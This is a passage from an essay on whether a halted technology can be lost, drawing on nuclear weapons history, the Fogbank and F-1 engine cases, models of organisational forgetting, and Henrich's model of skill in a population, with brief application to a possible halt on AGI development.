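MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the explicit knowledge behind nuclear weapons is public and will stay public. The American government published an official history of the first bombs in 1945, and by the late 1980s there was an illustrated coffee-table book on the subject. Nuclear physics textbooks will not disappear short of a social catastrophe.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge is not enough to build a weapon. Designers and production workers also need tacit knowledge, which the two compare to riding a bicycle. Most people can ride one but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to do it from written instructions. Skills decay without practice, and a skill is lost if everyone who has it dies without passing it on.

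MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from these premises that after a long enough gap in design and production ("say, two generations"), engineers could not simply copy the surviving drawings and objects. They would have to work out the missing skills themselves, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier than it was the first time. It would also be hard to tell whether the engineers had recovered the old skill or created a different one, as it is for archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools.

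By "uninvention", MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore mean a lapse in know-how, since the principles would remain in libraries. Their claim was about how much work a country would need to do to rebuild the weapons. They did not claim that disarmament was likely, or discuss whether it was desirable.

Their evidence came from the history of the first American bombs, the experience of the countries that followed, and interviews with weapons designers.

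### From a few dozen scientists to 3,000

The first atomic bombs came from Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico that opened in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Physicists already understood the idea of the bomb well enough for one of them to explain it to new staff in five lectures. Many thought only producing the nuclear material would be difficult. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought its job would be too easy.

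In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the bomb's theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned space for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Much of the rest came from practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated. The military had no suitable parts to sell them, so they had to design their own and learn to shape materials that no factory had handled. In mid-1944 they abandoned one of their planned designs when a material behaved differently from earlier samples, and Oppenheimer considered resigning. When the work moved into a branch of physics that few of them knew, their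 calculations were too formal to help much. They reportedly got most of their intuition for the problem from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert.

This history shows that nuclear physics alone was not enough to build a bomb. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists might instead have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. They think the history favors tacit knowledge, but the historians they relied on had not been trying to distinguish the two.

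### How other countries copied the first bomb

If drawings were enough, countries that had them should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did. The Soviet Union is close to a clean test of this. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of one of the first bombs in June 1945. No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safer than using his team's own design.

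The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton was asked why he needed as many as 70 people at his first design centre, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and that Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the experimental work. The scientists had little experience of manufacturing, so the government brought in senior engineers to run it. The finished bomb had only minor differences from the American one.

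Britain had people as well as documents, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, several of these scientists wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work. They could list the bomb's components, but they had not worked in every area of the laboratory and often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. A 1944 plan had assumed fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design, partly for safety, so the bomb was not the copy they had planned.

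MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled dates for each programme. Those for the first five countries to test a bomb are the best documented.

| Country | Work began | First test | What the designers started with |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Published physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's detailed description of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and their written recollections |
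| France | 1955 | 1960 | Apparently no earlier design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but no one with experience of weapons design |

The durations can't show how hard the design work was, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually cost far more. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after the war, and the British weapons team struggled to get skilled staff released from other government departments. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can separate these causes, and they decline to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

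Only one programme had the material from the start. In 1952 the American government set up a second laboratory at Livermore, California, whose cleared staff could see all the drawings and data from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. Its first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Its first success came in March 1955. However, Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy a Los Alamos bomb.

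Some of the evidence counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi. After the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if success depended on skills that only the Americans had. Hydrogen bombs also spread more easily than atomic bombs. The United States took seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge probably matters more for the first step than for later ones.

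Later programmes could buy equipment that the first ones had to build. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s with ample money, searched published research thoroughly and bought many items from Western companies, but it still had no weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. International inspectors found that its main weakness was a lack of skilled staff, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed a reactor that Iraq may have intended to use. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it.

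### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By the late 1980s designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, known as codes. The codes should have made the designers' skill explicit if anything had.

The designers said that it had not. Every computer code relied on approximations, and one designer estimated that codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50. The designers considered a prediction good if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it. They needed what they called judgement to choose approximations and to know when not to trust a result. One had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject kept changing.

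They said a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Others put the number slightly higher. Designers worked as a group, with senior designers reviewing every proposal, and few proposals reached a test.

Production depended on judgement too. For each weapon type, factories asked Livermore 150 to 200 times a month whether a part with a small scratch or other flaw was still usable. One weapons expert wrote that documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, because suppliers close, materials change and workers learn to fill gaps in the specifications.

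These witnesses had an interest in stressing the need for experience. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which would do little harm if codes could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough. A better objection is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, which leave less margin for error than simpler ones, so the interviews may exaggerate how much judgement a country would need to start again.

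### Limits that the authors accepted

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave reasons not to overstate their conclusion. People would still know that nuclear weapons work. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. After the American explosions showed that it was, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. Later programmes could also concentrate on one proven route, while the Americans had paid for several at once. Reinvention is therefore easier than invention in an important respect, even if each lost skill is as hard to acquire as before.

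If AGI development halted before anybody had built an AGI, developers who later resumed the work would not have this advantage. They would know how far earlier systems had got, but not that AGI was within reach.

Skills could also come from civilian nuclear power and some conventional military and industrial work, which use related expertise and would continue under a ban on weapons work alone.

Finally, the known programmes were large because governments wanted reliable arsenals, and a less ambitious group might take short cuts. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that their research does not rule out somebody making a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa's small programme had gone some way in this direction. They could not say how likely such an attempt was to succeed, because no one was known to have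 tried the simplest routes.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it would delay the return of nuclear weapons without preventing it. After a long gap, even a country with complete records would need considerable time and effort to build them, and inspectors and intelligence agencies might detect the work before it succeeded. This depends on other countries looking for such work, and on control of nuclear materials, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought just as necessary as the loss of skill.

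### What happened after testing stopped

The United States had already paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Designers who remembered the period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in computer programs grew as some senior staff left. One said that young people in particular believed the calculations once "the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

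The present pause has lasted much longer. The United States carried out the last of its more than one thousand tests in September 1992, the year Congress cut off funding for them and left half-finished experiments in the Nevada desert. The United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the halt has been a matter of policy. The government replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme that costs billions of dollars a year and uses computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspections to judge whether old weapons still work.

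The change affected testing and maintenance skills differently, and the loss is clearest in testing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how President Bill Clinton ordered the Department of Energy in 1993 to stay able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists they could call back. In 2001 the Bush administration aimed to cut the period to 18 months. By 2017 the department thought it could carry out a simple test in 6 to 10 months with waivers, but would need 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

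Outside experts doubted these figures. A study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in 2021 that the government would struggle to meet its deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who said the testing process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force counted 15 specialities that a test would require.

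This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi more directly than their own historical cases do. The documents survived and the government was paying people to stay ready, yet the ability still faded within thirty years. But these are estimates of readiness by people who were worried about it, and nobody has checked them by attempting a test. Even the pessimists estimated a delay of years, for a country that still had the weapons and the test site.

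The United States last set off a nuclear test explosion in 1992. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but a few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Fox News that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The halt still held in early 2026. A designer who was thirty in 1992 turns 64 in 2026, so the generation that learned its trade from full tests has almost left the workforce.

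### Whether the designers' skill disappeared or changed

In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, McNamara (2006), an anthropologist who spent six years observing scientists at Los Alamos, judged the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after nuclear testing ended. Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories proposed to certify without a test.

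McNamara found plenty of anxiety about lost knowledge. Staff joked to her that they were dinosaurs and relics, and one senior engineer asked how anybody could save a dying culture. But she thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had defined the problem too narrowly. Scientists at the laboratories still belonged to a community that believed nuclear weapons kept the country safe, and that belief gave them a reason to develop new ways of assessing weapons when the old way ended.

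Her evidence mostly concerns confidence. The absence of a public challenge shows that officials trusted the laboratories, but not that the laboratories were right, and the episode of 1958 to 1961 shows how far trust and accuracy can diverge. The American case also doesn't meet MacKenzie and Spinardi's condition of a gap with no new generation of designers, because the United States spent billions of dollars a year recruiting and training one.

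Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, made a more direct objection in 2007. He argued that weapons skill is spread across many specialities, not held by a few dozen designers, and that it changes form instead of vanishing when working conditions change. The history of training at the laboratories fits his account. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson divided that history into "charismatic", "routine" and "virtual" periods. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists in the virtual period learning to reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s and to convert old codes for new kinds of computer.

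Sims's point weakens any prediction based on the retirement of one small group. MacKenzie and Spinardi also reported how much depended on machinists and inspectors, which supports a wider count. However, a weapon needs all its specialities at once, as Greek fire did. Spreading the skills among more people makes them less likely to be lost only if several people know each part or related industries continue to teach it.

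It is harder to tell whether the new skill can do the same work as the old one. In May 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of American warheads, completed the first B61-13, a new version of a bomb whose design dates from the 1960s, without an explosive test. This shows that the laboratories can adapt a proven design and persuade the government to accept it, but not that they could produce a wholly new one with the same assurance. In 1993 a group of 22 current and former leaders of Los Alamos discussed this risk, and one predicted that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons. Having spent their careers on testing, they were inclined to think it essential, but they were also the people best placed to know how often confident predictions had failed.

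Joseph Masco, another anthropologist who studied Los Alamos, described the original aim of stewardship as "a kind of technological cryogenics" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus). The plan was to freeze bombs and their makers' knowledge at 1992 levels and thaw them in an emergency. Masco concluded that the laboratories could not stop time completely. A government that wanted to keep any halted technology in reserve would probably face the same problem. It could preserve the files, but it would need to give people real work to maintain their skill.

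### Fogbank

The best-documented loss in the American programme involved a classified material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for years, until 1989, and then closed. In 2000 the government began a programme to extend the warhead's life by decades, which required more Fogbank.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained what went wrong in a March 2009 report on refurbishing old weapons. The agency in charge had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left. Its managers had recognised Fogbank early as one of the programme's greatest risks, but they did not carry out their plans to reduce that risk. The auditors found that the problem added $69 million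 in costs and caused a delay of at least a year, and that the delay made it harder for the Navy to keep its missiles supplied.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, published in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, is the laboratory's own account of how a new team rebuilt the process in a new plant from the surviving records. The team followed the old steps as closely as it could, but the product fell short of the required quality. The team eventually traced the problem to one ingredient. Modern suppliers cleaned it more thoroughly than their predecessors had, which removed an impurity that the quality of the final material depended on.

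Nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered, so better records would not have saved the process, and a retired worker could not have told the new team what to look for. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the vulnerable part of know-how was in people's heads, but here it was in the supply chain. Similarly, the smiths who made Damascus steel probably depended on traces of vanadium that they could not detect. The case also fits weapons experts' warning to the two sociologists that an equivalent material is never exactly equivalent.

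About nineteen years passed between the closure of the old Fogbank plant and success in the new one, and the recovery work, including construction, took around eight of them. The recovery team had money, partial records, finished Fogbank from old warheads and the knowledge that the process had once worked. It ended up understanding the material better than the original makers had, and could control its quality more closely. Reinvention can thus leave people with more know-how than they lost, though only after they have done research that the first makers managed without.

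Fogbank is only one material in one warhead, and its story is well known partly because government auditors investigated it. Other parts of the system took longer to restore. Ritchie notes that when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium components, stopped work, officials estimated that moving its capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Los Alamos certified its first replacement component in 2007, eighteen years after production at Rocky Flats ended, and then made only a few dozen. American law calls for a capacity of 80 a year by 2030, and the agency has said it will miss that date. Safety rules, budgets and political disputes caused much of the delay, so lost skill explains only part of the time the organisation took to recover.

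### Taking apart a whole system

Nick Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, treats a country's nuclear weapons as the output of a large system that people must constantly maintain. In his account, the system consists of materials, skills, institutions and the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary. Disarmament becomes hard to reverse when these elements decay and the links between them break.

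Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, people stop making something, but the parts of the system survive and can be reconnected fairly easily. In strong decline, the people have gone, the equipment no longer exists and the rules or beliefs have changed, so the system is very difficult to put back together. The US government tried to keep its ability to carry out nuclear tests in weak decline, but Ritchie argues that this ability drifted towards strong decline anyway.

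The rest of the American programme also began to decline in the 1990s, without any decision to disarm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons and military careers in the field lost prestige. Factories closed over safety and environmental failures, and experienced staff left the laboratories. Critics called this structural disarmament. Congress then commissioned studies of the lost expertise and funded stewardship, and the decline slowed. Sims and his colleague Christopher Henke later described this response as repair, and stressed how much effort it took to keep old warheads in the same condition.

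Ritchie takes this as evidence that the system would break down quickly if a government decided to disarm. The inference is plausible, because the decline began while the government still wanted the weapons. But the same history shows that a rich state can reverse the decline if it notices in time, and Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed. The nearest case is South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal.

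He doesn't claim that disarmament could be permanent. A disarmed state determined to rearm, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, would probably succeed. He therefore asks how much irreversibility is enough, and treats it as a scale. At one end, a country dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and factories. Further along, it closes the factories and lets the skills lapse. Further still, it gives up its civilian nuclear industry, because reactors and fuel plants would help it to start again. Each step makes rearming take longer, but the country also has to give up more things that it wants for other reasons. A halt on AGI would raise the same problem, since the chips and software that developers use also serve many other purposes.

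Ritchie describes more fully what governments do with weapons scientists, which MacKenzie and Spinardi had only sketched. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and its partners feared that unpaid scientists would take their skills to other countries. They set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that paid former weapons staff to do other research, and a programme to bring commercial work to Russia's closed nuclear cities. These schemes gave the scientists a reason not to sell what they knew, but also kept many of them working in related fields, where some of the skills a weapons programme needs would stay in use.

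## How fast skills fade and how many practitioners keep them alive

The American nuclear programme lost skills over decades, but its history doesn't show how fast skills fade in general or how many trained people are needed to keep a technique alive. Economists have estimated the rate of loss from factory records, and anthropologists have modelled the number. The F-1 rocket engine is a useful comparison because its makers foresaw the loss and tried to prevent it.

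### The F-1 engine

Rocketdyne, an American manufacturer, built the F-1 engine for the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. The engine last flew in 1973. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* reports that no complete set of Saturn V drawings ever existed, because each contractor kept its own papers and some of the information was only in the workers' heads. By that account, neither the popular story that NASA threw away the blueprints nor the usual rebuttal that it kept them all is quite right. The large purpose-built tools went for scrap.

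The engine's records were in better shape than the rest. Rocketdyne's F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program filled twenty volumes with material on the engine's parts and assembly. Its staff also taped interviews with the people who had designed and built the engines, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. Several complete engines went into storage.

In 1992, almost twenty years after the F-1 engine last flew, NASA considered using it again, and Rocketdyne worked out what a restart would take. It counted 248 current employees with F-1 experience and 76 available retirees. It estimated that reopening the production line would cost $315 million, about 18 per cent of the $1.77 billion cost of the original eight-year development, both in 1991 dollars. The estimate apparently left out the special test stands, and it came from a company that hoped for the order.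 Rocketdyne had, however, resumed making engines for the Delta rocket in 1989 after a gap of 21 years. NASA never ordered more F-1 engines, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

Twenty years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama returned to the engine. Most of the younger ones knew engines that burn hydrogen, but the F-1 burned kerosene. In SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), one of the engineers said they began with the drawings and data packages and then studied an engine they had on hand.

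The team lacked the original tools and had no record of each engine's quirks. The seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted, and plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that the team had to work out the chemistry of replacements.

The hardest thing to recover was a sense of which flaws mattered. In one metal plate, the engineers found a hole that a worker had started in the wrong place before moving the drill and continuing. The plate had stayed in the engine. A modern factory might have scrapped it, but the original builders knew what the engine could tolerate. The new team had to infer that judgement from the parts the builders had accepted.

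The team scanned the engine's parts to build a detailed computer model. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012), presented that August, describes the scanning work. In January 2013 the engineers fired the gas generator, a small part of the engine that drives its fuel pumps, using components from an engine that the Smithsonian had kept in almost pristine condition. Modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. Training was one of the aims, and a manager told NASA that hands-on work with such hardware helps make staff "smart buyers" of what industry sells them. Some of the original Rocketdyne engineers advised the team.

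Nobody fired a complete F-1. NASA had also paid a team led by Dynetics, which included Rocketdyne, to study a modern version called the F-1B. Day's *A mighty thunderous silence* reports that NASA then dropped its studies of reviving the engine and the tests at Marshall stopped. Maas's statement in criticalmaas that the F-1 had to be "almost entirely re-engineered in 2013" goes too far, because the new design stayed on paper and the team changed much of the engine by choice, to make it cheaper. For example, they cut one section from 5,600 parts to 40.

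The exercise showed that engineers with drawings, an intact engine and a few veterans could get a major component running again after about forty years. It did not show how long a full rebuild would have taken, and one engine is not enough to estimate how fast skills fade.

### The standard model of forgetting

Factories usually need fewer hours of labour for each unit as they make more of a product. Economists call this a learning curve, and for a long time they measured a factory's experience by its cumulative output, which can never fall. The standard model of organisational forgetting lets experience fall:

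K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is the number of units the factory makes that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that the factory retains. If λ equals 1, no experience fades and K is cumulative output.

Suppose that a factory has made ten aircraft a month for many years and that λ is 0.95. Each month it loses 5 per cent of its stock of experience and gains ten units, so the stock settles at 200, where the loss and the gain are equal. If production stops for twelve months, the stock falls to 200 × 0.95¹², or about 108, which is 54 per cent of its previous level. If the factory then returns to ten aircraft a month, the shortfall of 92 shrinks by 5 per cent a month, and after a year the stock has only recovered to about 150.

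Losing 46 per cent of experience reduces ability by much less than 46 per cent. Aircraft makers have long used a rule of thumb that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed to build an aircraft by a fifth. By that rule, a fall in experience to 54 per cent of its earlier level raises the labour needed by about 22 per cent. A ten-year stop would leave 0.2 per cent of the experience, and the next aircraft would need about seven times as many hours. That last figure is a large extrapolation, because researchers have estimated λ mainly from factories that slowed down, not from ones that closed for a decade.

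Researchers estimate λ by trying different values and keeping the one that makes K best explain how much a factory produced with its labour and equipment. The estimate depends heavily on which other factors they account for, as the history of one famous set of ships shows.

### Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. The yards' output per worker rose very quickly, and the ships became a textbook example of learning by doing.

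Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used monthly records from more than a dozen shipyards to relate each yard's output to its labour hours, its number of shipbuilding berths and its stock of experience. A typical estimate of λ, the share of experience a yard kept from one month to the next, was about 0.75. At that rate, only about 3 per cent of a yard's experience would remain after a year without production.

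Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary records in the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The fuller records let him account for changes in the mix of ships, which can look like forgetting because a yard's labour hours per ton rise when it moves from simple vessels to harder ones. He also tried different forms of the learning curve and examined the link between forgetting and labour turnover.

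Thompson's earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), linked rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to new capital equipment and falling quality. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. If machinery and lower standards produced part of the improvement, the learning curve overstates the gains from experience, and estimates of how quickly experience fades are also inaccurate.

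Thompson had better data, so his result deserves more weight than the original one. But it comes from yards that were working almost continuously in wartime. They might have retained nearly all their know-how from month to month and still lost much of it if they had closed for five years and their workers had moved away.

### The Lockheed L-1011

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses labour hours for individual Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliners, 250 of which were built between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Hours per aircraft fell while output grew. When orders collapsed in the second half of the 1970s, production dropped from about forty aircraft a year to around ten, and hours per aircraft rose again. Cumulative output was still growing, so it could not account for the rise.

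Benkard estimated λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.96, which leaves about 61 per cent after a year. He also accounted for a shorter model introduced late in the programme, and found that experience with the first model carried over to it only in part. Otherwise, he would have counted some of the cost of the new model as forgetting. Because a firm may also cut output when its costs rise, he used outside influences on demand to separate this effect from the effect of output on costs.

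Even so, the hours could have risen without anyone forgetting anything. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who analysed costs for the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, asked whether workers and managers on a slowing assembly line really forget or whether something else disrupts their work. Benkard linked the loss at Lockheed partly to layoffs and seniority rules. When a firm lays people off under such rules, senior workers can take over junior workers' jobs. Many of those who remain must then learn a new task, so the factory loses experience even if they all remember their old jobs.

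| Estimate | Product and data | λ per month | Share of experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships; monthly records for each yard | About 0.75 | About 3 per cent |
| Thompson | Liberty ships; primary records from the archives | Much closer to 1, possibly 1 | Possibly all of it |
| Benkard | L-1011; labour hours for individual aircraft | About 0.96 | About 61 per cent |

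The estimates in the table vary too widely to give a general rate. The two Liberty ship estimates cover the same yards, so the gap between them comes from differences in data and method. The airliner also differs from the ships in that Lockheed built it in small numbers over many years, and the slump was deep enough to break up the workforce.

All three estimates also measure efficiency in making a product that the factory was still making, not what happens to a design team or to the ability to solve a new problem. The F-1 suggests that some know-how lasts much longer than the stock of experience in the model. With λ at 0.96, less than one part in a thousand of a factory's experience would remain after 19 years, yet in 1992 Rocketdyne could still find 324 people who had worked on the engine and expected to restart production for a fraction of the original cost. The comparison is loose because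 the original $1.77 billion covered designing the engine as well as learning to build it. Still, the drawings, the stored engines and the people who had moved to other projects all preserved know-how that a count of recent output leaves out.

If AGI development were halted, q would fall to zero for the forbidden work, but λ would depend on what the developers did next. Those who kept building large computer systems would presumably lose less skill than those who left the industry.

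### Henrich's model of skill in a population

The forgetting model treats a factory as one unit with one stock of experience. Over longer periods a skill survives only if new people learn it, and the number of learners then matters. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of this process in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. It describes a population in which each person has some level of skill, z, at a craft such as making a fish-hook. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than their model, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. The change in the average skill from one generation to the next is:

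Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- α (alpha) is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the model's skill. It is larger for crafts that are hard to learn.
- β (beta) is the spread of the learners' results. A wide spread means more failures but also more people who surpass the model.
- N is the number of people who can learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- ε (epsilon) is a mathematical constant, about 0.577.

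Henrich derived the equation by assuming that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards high skill. The curve peaks α below the model's skill, and its average is εβ above the peak, so the learners' average is α − εβ below the model's skill. The model was the best of N people in the previous generation, and in a Gumbel distribution the best of N people is expected to be β ln N above their average. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore β ln N − α + εβ.

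Skill holds steady when the change is zero. Then α = β(ε + ln N), and dividing by β gives ln N = α/β − ε. The critical number of learners is therefore:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

When the number of learners exceeds the critical number N*, each generation's best performers more than make up for copying errors and the skill improves; with fewer learners, it declines. N* is about 1,700 for a craft with α/β = 8 and about 4,500 for one with α/β = 9, because each additional unit of α/β multiplies N* by about 2.7. A population of 4,000 learners would keep improving at the easier craft while slowly losing the harder one.

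Rearranging the equation shows that average skill changes by β ln(N/N*) per generation. A population at half its critical number loses 0.69β of skill a generation, and one at a tenth loses 2.3β. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a population can shrink considerably before its skills decline quickly. The decline can also stop before the skill disappears. If people fall back on simpler versions of a tool, which are easier to copy, α/β drops and the smaller population may be able to sustain the simple version.

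The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone can recognise and learn from the best practitioner, and that α and β stay the same whatever the level of skill. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for the crafts he wanted to explain, so the thresholds of 1,700 and 4,500 illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates for any real craft.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia when the sea was lower, and the rising sea cut them off more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the late eighteenth century, the island had a few thousand inhabitants. The Europeans recorded only about two dozen kinds of tools there. Aboriginal peoples across the strait had many more, including barbed spears, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

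The archaeologist Rhys Jones found signs that Tasmanians had once used a larger set of tools. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west of the island, older layers contained bone tools and many fish bones, but both had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Jones interpreted the change as cultural decline caused by isolation. In Henrich's account, the loss required no failure of intelligence, because the rising sea had left too few people learning from one another to sustain the most difficult crafts.

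Parts of this history are disputed. Ian Gilligan links the bone tools to making clothes, which people needed most during the last ice age. If he is right, Tasmanians could have stopped using the tools as the climate warmed, with no loss of ability. Other archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and shellfish supplied more fat for the effort. The historian Rebe Taylor has questioned whether the colonial records show that they avoided fish as completely as Jones believed. Some mainland tools may have come into use only after the sea had risen, in which case Tasmanians could not have lost them. Tasmanians were using bark canoes to reach offshore islands in the same millennia, which does not suggest a general decline.

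The timing also fits Henrich's model poorly. Bone tools disappeared from Rocky Cape more than 6,000 years, or some 240 generations, after the strait flooded. The model allows gradual decline, but one that slow would require the population to stay only just below the critical number for a very long time. Early stories of Tasmanian backwardness also served colonial purposes, so Aboriginal Tasmanians, who still live on the island, have good reason to ask for strong evidence before anyone repeats a version of those stories. The archaeology shows that people stopped making some things, but it is much weaker evidence that they had lost the ability to make them.

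### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments can measure a loss of skill directly, because researchers know what people could do at the start. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game. Players learned from demonstrations to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy one another's work over a series of trials. Designs deteriorated less and improved more often in larger groups, which were also more likely to keep both skills.

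*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that varied how many people each learner could learn from. In the first, people recreated a complicated picture with unfamiliar software and passed advice to the next "generation". After ten generations, the least skilled people with five teachers did better than the most skilled people with one. In the second, experts taught the first participants a set of climbing knots. Skill declined as people passed it on, but less so when learners had five teachers. The knot experiment is closer to the problem of preserving a technology because it started with full competence and measured what was lost.

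Other researchers found that learning from more people gave no advantage or made results worse. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) had people make paper aeroplanes and found no benefit from seeing the work of more predecessors. Nicolas Fay and colleagues also used paper aeroplanes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). The planes flew further with each generation when people learned from one predecessor, but did not improve when they learned from two or four. Learners with more examples apparently struggled to take in and use all the information.

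These results support part of Henrich's model, because they show that extra teachers help when learners can tell whose work is best and have time to study it. However, the groups never had more than sixteen members or practised for more than a few hours, so no experiment has tested a threshold of several thousand people over several generations.

### Whether population size explains real toolkits

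Outside the laboratory, the evidence from different societies conflicts. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Mark Collard and his colleagues have found the same link among small-scale farmers and herders, but not among hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits seem to depend more on the risk of failing to find food. The hunter-gatherer result is more relevant to Henrich's case because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers.

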